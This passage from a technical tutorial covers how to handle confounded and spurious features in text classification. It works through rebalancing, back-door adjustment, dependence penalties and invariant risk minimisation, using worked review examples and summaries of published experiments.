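A change in the hidden cause itself has the opposite effect. If the average of C₁ rises from 0 to 2, the error of a prediction from C₂ alone rises from 2 to 6. If the prediction also uses X at its original weight of 0.5, the error rises only from 1.5 to 2.5, because X rises along with C₁ and corrects for half of the change. Someone who discarded X because it was confounded would do much worse under this confounding shift than someone who kept it.

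### Choosing features separately for each environment

Zuo and Wang propose choosing the features again in each new environment. They first pool the training data and fit one predictor for every combination of features. They then record each predictor's error in each training environment, along with summaries of the features there, such as their spread and correlations. They use these records to learn a rule that chooses a predictor based on the summaries. In a new environment, the rule needs only the features, not the labels.

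In the example, extra noise makes X more variable and weakens its correlation with C₂, so the rule can learn to drop X when it sees these signs. Zuo and Wang tested it in 60 simulated environments where they had shifted the average of C₁ or added noise to C₂ or X. The average squared errors were:

| Training data | Learned rule | Always C₂ only | Always C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.11 | 3.38 | 2.29 |
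| No shifts in training | 2.42 | 3.83 | 2.42 |
| Few environments, very noisy labels | 2.80 | 3.52 | 2.49 |

The rule did best with the standard training data. If X had never failed in the training environments, the rule couldn't learn when to drop it. With few environments and noisy labels, the rule did worse than always keeping X. Always keeping X beat always dropping it, but this result depends on the mix of shifts. A third of the test environments had a shift in C₁, which makes the proxy especially valuable.

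A more flexible method, which adjusts the weight on every feature for each environment, had an error of only 1.81 with the standard training data. But it did worse than the rule when there were five or more irrelevant features, or when the training shifts were much weaker than the test shifts.

The gains on real data were smaller. Zuo and Wang predicted bicycle rentals in Washington from the weather, treating each day as a separate environment. The learned rule had an error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for always using all four weather features and 30.4 for the more flexible method. Weather plausibly affects how many people cycle, so this tests whether switching between features helps but is only weak evidence about confounded features. Predicting income in different US states involved too many features to try every combination, so Zuo and Wang used a version of their method that fits a single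 formula with every feature and, in each state, multiplies each feature by a number between 0 and 1. Its error was 0.6140, against 0.6165 for a simple model with every feature, a small gain compared with how much the results varied between groups of states.

In the income data, the flexible method with one fixed set of summaries had an error of 24.1 for Alaska, whose summaries were far outside the range of the training states. Zuo and Wang's method had an error of 0.89 for Alaska with the same kind of summaries. Their method can only shrink the weights in its shared formula, which limits how large its error can get in an unfamiliar state.

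No method of this kind can determine why the average of X changed. Suppose it rises by 2. If this is because C₁ rose, the error is 6 without X and 2.5 with it. If it is because somebody recalibrated the instrument that measures X, the error is 2 without X and 2.5 with it. The features look identical in both cases, so deciding whether to use X requires either some labels or some knowledge of what happened.

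### A rule for choosing

Someone who wants to change the label should look for something that affects it rather than change the confounded feature, however stable the correlation is.

For forecasting, the decision depends on which kind of change is most likely. If the change is in how common each value of the hidden cause is, we should usually keep the feature, because it helps us adjust to that change. If the link between the hidden cause and the feature may weaken, we should give the feature less weight. If that link may reverse, we have to compare what we would gain by using the feature with what we could lose.

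In the handwritten reviews, following the subject is right 80% of the time if nothing changes and 20% if the association reverses to −0.6. The adjective is right 75% of the time in either case. If p is the probability of a reversal, the two choices are equally accurate on average when:

0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.75

This gives p = 1/12, so we should ignore the subject if we think the probability of a reversal is above about 8%. If the worst we expect is a fall to 0.32, where the subject is right 66% of the time, the threshold is about 36%.

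These thresholds treat every mistake as equally bad. That may be reasonable for restaurant reviews, but a hospital could find it much worse to have most of its mistakes concentrated in one place than to have slightly more mistakes everywhere. It should then ignore the feature at a lower probability of reversal, or whenever it can't rule out a reversal. The worst-case theorem of Veitch and colleagues is most useful in this situation, provided its conditions hold.

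We can take more risk with the feature if we will find out quickly when its correlation with the label changes. On a new website, checking about 20 reviews by hand would reveal a complete reversal. If nobody will learn the true labels for years, as when predicting who will develop a slow disease, the feature could cause errors all that time, so we should want a much better reason to use it than a gain of 5 percentage points.

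## Training a predictor that does not rely on the feature

If we decide not to use a confounded feature, we can easily delete it when it is a column in a table. Text is harder. In a restaurant review we could blank out "pizza" and "sushi", but words like "crust" and "chopsticks" would still reveal the food, and a predictor could use those instead. When we can't remove the feature completely, we have to change the training data or the way we train. Which methods we can use depends on what we have recorded about each training case.

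### Rebalancing the data

If we know which food each review is about, we can weight the reviews so that food and sentiment are unrelated. Each combination should count for a quarter of the total, so its weight is 1/4 divided by its actual share:

| Review | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| pizza, positive | 640 | 0.625 | 400 |
| sushi, negative | 640 | 0.625 | 400 |
| pizza, negative | 160 | 2.5 | 400 |
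| sushi, positive | 160 | 2.5 | 400 |

Now α = 0, and in the handwritten version, where we misread a quarter of the adjectives, the subject predicts the label correctly in 800 of the 1,600 reviews after weighting, and the adjective does so in 1,200. Ordinary training on the weighted data will therefore produce a predictor that relies on the adjective. As we saw earlier, this lowers accuracy on the original website by 5 percentage points but protects us if the association reverses.

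However, a few reviews now have a large influence on the result. With n reviews, the weighted data are about as informative as n(1 − α²) equally weighted reviews, which is 1,024 here. We could instead discard reviews at random until each combination has 160, but that would leave only n(1 − α), or 640. If α were 0.9, the two figures would be 304 and 160. If α were 1, there would be no negative pizza reviews, so neither method would work.

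Rebalancing can also fail when the text contains other traces of the common cause. Suppose a reviewer's style reveals whether they are easy-going or fussy. The weights above change the share of positive reviews in each group:

| Reviewer | Subject | Positive before weighting | Positive after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-going | pizza | 87.5% | 64% |
| Easy-going | sushi | 87.5% | 97% |
| Fussy | pizza | 12.5% | 3% |
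| Fussy | sushi | 12.5% | 36% |

After weighting, sushi goes with praise within both groups, where the food made no difference before. A predictor that can recognise the style would therefore learn to use the food in the opposite direction. It would still use the style, since 71% of easy-going people's reviews are positive after weighting, compared with 29% of fussy people's.

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, find that balancing often does not remove the unwanted dependence from the causal graph. They recommend working out the graph before balancing. In our example's graph, food and style depend on sentiment only through temperament, so if we have recorded temperament, we should balance it against sentiment. Food and style would then both be uninformative about sentiment.

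If we haven't recorded temperament, we can add a copy of every review with the other food written in. This gives 800 reviews of each combination of temperament and food. The share of positive reviews stays at 87.5% among easy-going people and 12.5% among fussy people, whichever food the review is about, so using the food doesn't improve a predictor's accuracy, even if it also detects the style. But the predictor will still use the style. Each copy also has to keep the original's sentiment and leave out details that only fit the original food, such as crusts.

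### Adjusting for a common cause we have measured

Sometimes we know the common cause for the training cases but won't know it for new ones. For example, we might survey the reviewers on our website but not those on the next. We can then use a formula from causal inference called *back-door adjustment*:

adjusted P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, U = u) × P(U = u)

The sum runs over the values of the common cause. An ordinary forecast uses P(U = u | X) as the last factor. Since 90% of pizza reviews come from easy-going people, this forecast gives pizza an 80% chance of praise (0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125). The adjusted forecast instead uses the share of easy-going people among all reviewers, which is 50%, and gives pizza a 50% chance (0.5 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.125). The result for sushi is also 50%, so the food no longer affects the forecast.

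In *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016), Landeiro and Culotta applied this formula to text. They trained a logistic regression, which adds up a score for each word and converts the total into a probability. They included the common cause as an extra feature. To classify a new text, they computed the probability once for each possible value of the common cause and took the weighted average.

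A linear model shows why including U as a feature helps. Suppose the label is β₁X + β₂U plus noise, and the best linear prediction of U from X has slope δ₁. If we leave U out, the coefficient of X becomes β₁ + β₂δ₁. In our reviews, β₁ is 0, β₂ is 0.75 and δ₁ is 0.8, so the food gets a coefficient of 0.6, all of it due to temperament. If we include U, the food's coefficient falls to 0.

Adding the common cause as a single feature may not be enough when the model has thousands of words. Training usually penalises large coefficients, and spreading the effect of the common cause over many words can incur a smaller penalty than giving the new feature a large coefficient. Landeiro and Culotta therefore recorded the common cause as 10 instead of 1, so that a small coefficient would have a large effect.

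They tested this on 6,000 Twitter users, predicting whether each lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the common cause. They selected users so that up to 90% of the New Yorkers in the training data were men, then changed or reversed this imbalance in the test data. When the shift was large, the stronger adjustment was about 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression. When there was no shift, it was at most about 2 points less accurate. The adjustment removed nearly all the influence of words like "makeup" and "bestie" on the predictions, while preserving most of the influence of "brooklyn" and "dodgers".

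Discarding users until the data were balanced worked just as well on Twitter. But the same approach did about ten points worse than the other methods at predicting the sentiment of film reviews, where the confounder was whether the film was a horror film. Only 5% of the favourable reviews were of horror films, so balancing the data meant discarding most of them.

Landeiro and Culotta also studied a naturally occurring reversal. They used the speeches of Canadian members of parliament to predict whether each member was a Liberal or a Conservative. The Liberals governed in the 36th Parliament and the Conservatives in the 39th, so words typical of a governing party went from indicating Liberals to indicating Conservatives. With five examples from the new parliament, balancing was 5 to 15 points more accurate than the other methods. The adjusted model became more accurate than balancing once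 they had 58 examples.

A later paper, *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2018), examines smaller, natural shifts. Its classifiers predicted the party of members of the US Congress from tweets, training on tweets from late 2013 and testing on later ones. As the correlation between party and tweeting about healthcare changed by up to 0.4, the F1 score of ordinary logistic regression, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.79 to 0.64. The adjusted model scored about 0.08 higher at the largest shift. Other things also changed over those years, so the shift may not explain the whole fall. Healthcare is also hardly a common cause here, since belonging to a party affects what politicians tweet about and not the reverse. Still, the study is evidence that such associations do change without researchers manipulating the data.

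The method needs accurate records of the common cause. On the Twitter data, the adjustment raised the F1 score from 0.78 to 0.82 when Landeiro and Culotta used the recorded genders, but much of this gain disappeared as they replaced more of the records with incorrect ones. Errors in the questionnaire that measured our reviewers' temperament made the adjustment less effective in the same way.

Adjusting for the wrong variable can make predictions slightly worse. In Yelp reviews, adjusting for the type of business improved the F1 score by up to 20% when that association shifted, but adjusting for the reviewer's gender lowered it slightly. Gender had little influence on the words reviewers used.

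The adjusted forecasts can also be too cautious. A handwritten review with a favourable adjective has a 75% chance of being positive. The chance is 95% if the reviewer is easy-going and 30% if the reviewer is fussy. The adjusted forecast is about 63%, because the formula averages over reviewers as if the adjective gave no evidence about who wrote the review. We would still guess "positive", so this matters only if we use the probabilities.

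### Penalising dependence on an attribute

Another approach is to leave the data alone and penalise the predictor for treating the two foods differently. Veitch and colleagues minimise:

average loss + λ × difference between the two sets of predictions

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The *maximum mean discrepancy* measures the difference by comparing two whole distributions, and it is zero only if they are the same. We have to know the attribute for each training case, but we don't need edited texts.

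The right comparison depends on the causal graph, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of traces of invariance. If the label causes the text, we use the *conditional* penalty, which compares predictions for pizza and sushi separately within positive and negative reviews. If the text causes the label and a common cause produces the association, we use the *marginal* penalty, which compares all predictions for one value of the attribute with all those for the other.

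The marginal penalty can go wrong when the label comes first, as in the handwritten reviews. A predictor that uses only the adjective predicts "positive" for 65% of pizza reviews and 35% of sushi reviews, because pizza reviews are positive more often. The conditional penalty is zero for this predictor, but the marginal penalty is not. One way to reduce the marginal penalty is to count pizza as a reason to predict "negative", which would make the predictor depend on the food.

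Something like this may have happened in one of Veitch and colleagues' experiments. They trained BERT on Amazon reviews from the clothing, shoes and jewellery category to predict whether the product had the tag "Clothing". This label comes before the text, since what someone buys affects what they write. The attribute was the review's sentiment, with one or two stars counting as unfavourable and four or five as favourable. When they swapped favourable and unfavourable adjectives in the reviews, the conditional penalty made the predictions change less, while the marginal penalty made them change more.

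The other task, from the previous section, was to predict whether readers found a review helpful. Veitch and colleagues set different vote thresholds for favourable and unfavourable reviews, dropped some reviews without votes, and relabelled some borderline ones. In the training data, helpfulness and sentiment agreed 30% of the time, so α = 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

Readers vote after reading the text, so the marginal penalty was the right one here. Models trained with it stayed much more accurate than the model trained without a penalty, which did worse than guessing when agreement rose to 80% (α = 0.6).

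However, the association is not quite the kind the theory describes, because the threshold depended directly on sentiment and no common cause, such as the kind of product, affected both sentiment and votes. Veitch and colleagues also tested their penalties on an association they had not created, between negation and contradiction in MNLI. The crowdworkers wrote each sentence to fit a label, so the conditional penalty should be the right one. It greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation, with only a small loss in overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty brought no improvement.

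If λ is too large, the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to give every case the same answer. This happened with the strongest penalties on MNLI, and accuracy on the worst combination fell to zero.

Schrouff and colleagues warn that a penalty and rebalancing can interfere with each other, so we also can't simply combine them. In the "helpful" votes example, the marginal penalty works because the amount of detail in a review is unrelated to its sentiment. Weighting the reviews by votes and sentiment selects on an effect of detail, so detail and sentiment generally become associated. The penalty would then discourage the predictor we want, which uses only the detail.

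### Using several environments

If our data come from several websites, we can look for relations that hold on all of them, even when we know neither the common cause nor which feature to worry about. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, searches for a representation of the data for which the same prediction rule is best in every environment (here, every website).

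This is too hard to solve directly, so researchers normally use a penalty called IRMv1. It asks whether the predictions in each environment would improve if we multiplied all the scores by a number slightly above or below 1. If so, the predictor is too cautious or too confident there. IRMv1 minimises:

Σ over environments (loss + λ × slope²)

The slope is the rate at which the loss changes as we start to scale up the scores.

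Suppose the correlation between food and sentiment is 0.9 on website A and 0.3 on website B. We code positive sentiment as +1 and negative as −1 and measure squared error. For the pooled data, the best rule that uses only the food gives pizza a score of 0.6 and sushi −0.6. The best rule that uses only our reading of the adjective gives a score of 0.5 when we read it as positive and −0.5 when we read it as negative.

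| Rule | Loss on A | Loss on B | Slope on A | Slope on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.28 | 1.00 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| Adjective | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary training selects the food predictor because its losses add up to 1.28, compared with 1.50 for the adjective. But the food predictor is underconfident on A and overconfident on B. With λ = 10, the IRM penalty for this raises its total to 1.28 + 10 × (0.36² + 0.36²) = 3.87, while the adjective's total stays at 1.50. IRM therefore selects the adjective, even though no one labeled the food as suspect.

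If the correlation were 0.6 on both websites, both slopes for the food would also be zero, and IRM would select the food, as ordinary training does. IRM can detect an unstable association only if that association varies within the training data.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRM on associations with three origins. In one version the label caused the unwanted feature, in another the two had a common cause, and in the third the association came from selection. They tried each version on three tasks: predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, which of four topics a news article was about, and whether a plot description belonged to a thriller or a romance. They used a fixed language model, DistilBERT, to turn each text into a list of numbers, and trained only a linear predictor on those numbers.

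Each experiment had two training environments in which the association differed in strength, and a test environment in which it was reversed. IRM did better than ordinary training in all nine tests, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but on data like the training set it did worse in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

Both the smallest gain and the largest loss came from confounding:

| Task | Training setting, ordinary | Training setting, IRM | Reversed, ordinary | Reversed, IRM |
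|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful book reviews | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| News topics | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| Film genres | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |

To create the confounding, Grunenwald and colleagues gave each text a hidden class, which sometimes replaced the correct label. They also inserted a neutral word to indicate the hidden class. The word indicated the wrong class 1% of the time in one training environment, 10% of the time in the other, and always in the test. The test used the correct labels, so the training and test scores are for slightly different tasks.

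The confounding results also need more confirmation than the others. To find a good value of λ, Grunenwald and colleagues tried four values on each task with four amounts of label error. They write that every version of IRM beat ordinary training, but their table for this search shows ordinary training ahead of every version in all 12 confounding settings. The table may come from a different set-up or contain wrong numbers. They also chose λ by looking at accuracy on reversed data, which nobody would have before using a predictor in a new place.

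### Which link has to vary

In these experiments, only the link between the common cause and the inserted word varied. Grunenwald and colleagues argue that IRM fails if the link between the common cause and the label varies instead.

Suppose readers usually label a review by its wording, but in a fraction g of cases they go by the reviewer's reputation as easy-going or fussy. Reputation is unrelated to the wording, so it agrees with the wording half the time by chance. The wording therefore matches the label in a fraction 1 − g/2 of the reviews.

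If g is 0.4 on both websites, the wording predicts the label correctly 80% of the time on both. If easy-going people have a much stronger preference for pizza on one website than on the other, the food's relation to the label differs between the websites. IRM can then learn to use the wording and ignore the food.

Suppose g is 0.2 on one website and 0.6 on the other, so the wording is right 90% of the time on the first and 70% on the second. Any forecast based on the wording will be too cautious on one or too confident on the other, so IRM penalises the genuine feature as well. With a strong enough penalty, the predictor may forecast 50% for everything.

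Grunenwald and colleagues write that IRM "systematically fails" in this case, but that seems too strong when the label comes before the text. In the handwritten reviews, we read the adjective correctly 75% of the time however strongly temperament affects opinion. As long as half the reviews on each website are positive, the adjective is equally reliable on every website, and IRM can still find it.

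The share of positive reviews has to stay the same, though. If 50% of reviewers are easy-going on one website and 90% on another, a favourable adjective means a 75% chance of praise on the first and a 92% chance on the second. The best forecast therefore differs between the websites, even though neither link has changed. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the share of each label constant for this reason.

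Back-door adjustment is less fragile than IRM here. Landeiro and Culotta designed it for changes in the link between the common cause and the label, and it can handle them because the modeler specifies the common cause. IRM relies entirely on differences between environments, which may affect genuine features too.

This may help explain why IRM has a mixed record. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work in which IRM had no consistent advantage when data sources differed naturally, but did better when researchers built environments around a known bias. On the tabular data about people discussed in the previous section, IRM was much less accurate than ordinary training. We should expect IRM to work better if we can name the unwanted association and find sources where that association clearly differs.

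### When finding the stable features is too hard

Even if the environments differ in the right way, we may not have enough data or computing power to find the stable features. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study this problem in a simplified setting where all the relations are linear. There are d features, and k independent linear combinations of them have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation may vary for other combinations.

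They measure how much the environments differ by a number γ, based on how far the average values of the unstable features move between environments when the stable ones are held fixed. If the environments don't differ in how the unstable features depend on the label, no amount of data is enough. Otherwise, under some further conditions, we need about this many cases from each environment:

constant × k(d − k) / (number of environments × γ²)

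If we double the number of environments, we need half as many cases from each, so the total stays the same. If we double γ, we need a quarter as many. Two very different websites can therefore be more useful than ten similar ones. The environments also have to differ in enough ways, since a large difference in how people write about food gives us no information about some other unstable feature.

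Zhou and colleagues construct cases where trying every possibility would find the stable direction from a reasonable amount of data, but no efficient method can find it even approximately. A method counts as efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.

Trying every possible set of features quickly becomes impractical. If 4 of 20 features are stable, there are 4,845 sets of four to check. If 40 of 200 are stable, there are more than 10⁴² sets of 40.

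The proof assumes that a related problem, finding a few predictive features hidden among many, has no efficient solution. Computer scientists have reasons to suspect that similar problems have none either, but Zhou and colleagues do not derive their assumption from any established one. The result also concerns the worst case, and they list several situations where efficient methods work, for example when each unstable feature's correlation with the label visibly changes between environments and each stable feature's correlation does not.

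In simulations with 20 features, the best efficient method tested needed up to 27 times as many cases as checking every set of features. The gap can therefore be large in practice, although the simulated data were not the hard cases from the proof.

Their experiments on photographs are weaker evidence that diversity itself matters. In one, models had to recognise blond hair, which was correlated with gender. Between the "low diversity" and "high diversity" settings, accuracy on the worst group rose from 82% to 90% for IRM, but it also rose from 76% to 89% for ordinary training, which doesn't use the environments. The unwanted association was much weaker in the "high diversity" setting, which is enough to explain most of the improvement.

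Zhou and colleagues suggest a check before using a method like IRM. We calculate each feature's correlation with the label in every environment, then subtract the smallest correlation from the largest. On websites A and B, the difference is 0.6 for the food and 0 for the adjective, so the two are easy to tell apart. If the difference is small for every feature, we should look for a website less like the ones we have before collecting more reviews from those.

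### Checking that it worked

A predictor that uses only the adjective should be about equally accurate however food and sentiment are associated. We can test a predictor by reweighting held-out reviews to reverse the association, as we did with the first website in the previous section. If it relies on the original association, it will be much less accurate on the reweighted reviews. If its accuracy rises instead, it has probably learned to use the food in the opposite direction.

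Reweighting covers only associations we know about, and it can disturb others, as it did with temperament and style. We should therefore also edit individual cases and see whether the predictions change.

Grunenwald and colleagues did this with film reviews. In training, they inserted Morgan Freeman's name mostly into favourable reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into unfavourable ones. They then tested each predictor on unedited reviews and on copies with the misleading name:

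| Training | Unedited reviews | Misleading actor | Fall, favourable reviews | Fall, unfavourable reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 57.4% | 15.1 points | 22.1 points |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 71.6% | 67.1% | −5.1 points | 14.8 points |

IRM's accuracy fell by only about 5 points on average, partly because the two names had opposite effects. The penalty reversed the effect of Adam Sandler's name, so inserting it into favourable reviews made the model *more* accurate. It left much of the effect of the other name, which still misled the model about unfavourable reviews. Because opposite changes can cancel in an average, we should look at the results for each label separately and count how many individual predictions change.

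We also need to know how much accuracy we lost and why. Some loss in the training setting is unavoidable, because the food was useful for prediction there. In the handwritten reviews, accuracy should fall by 5 points, from 80% to 75%. If it fell to 65%, the method would have discarded some of the information in the adjective too.

With real data we don't know what the loss should be, but we can compare predictors on cases where the unwanted feature doesn't help. The unedited film reviews had no inserted names, so giving up the names doesn't explain why IRM was 4.3 points less accurate on them. The strong penalty also removed some useful information. With λ = 10, accuracy over all the test reviews was 74.5%, slightly above the 73.9% for ordinary training, but the misleading names still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points on average.

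Choosing λ therefore means deciding how much accuracy to give up for less reliance on the feature. Landeiro and Culotta suggest a way to choose the strength of their own adjustment using only the training data. They resample the data to create many pairs of training and test sets with different associations, then pick the strength whose average score is high and varies little between pairs. The same procedure would work for a penalty if we have recorded the unwanted feature. If we know only which website each review came from, we can leave out one website at a time and test on it, though this won't test for a reversal unless one of our websites already has one.
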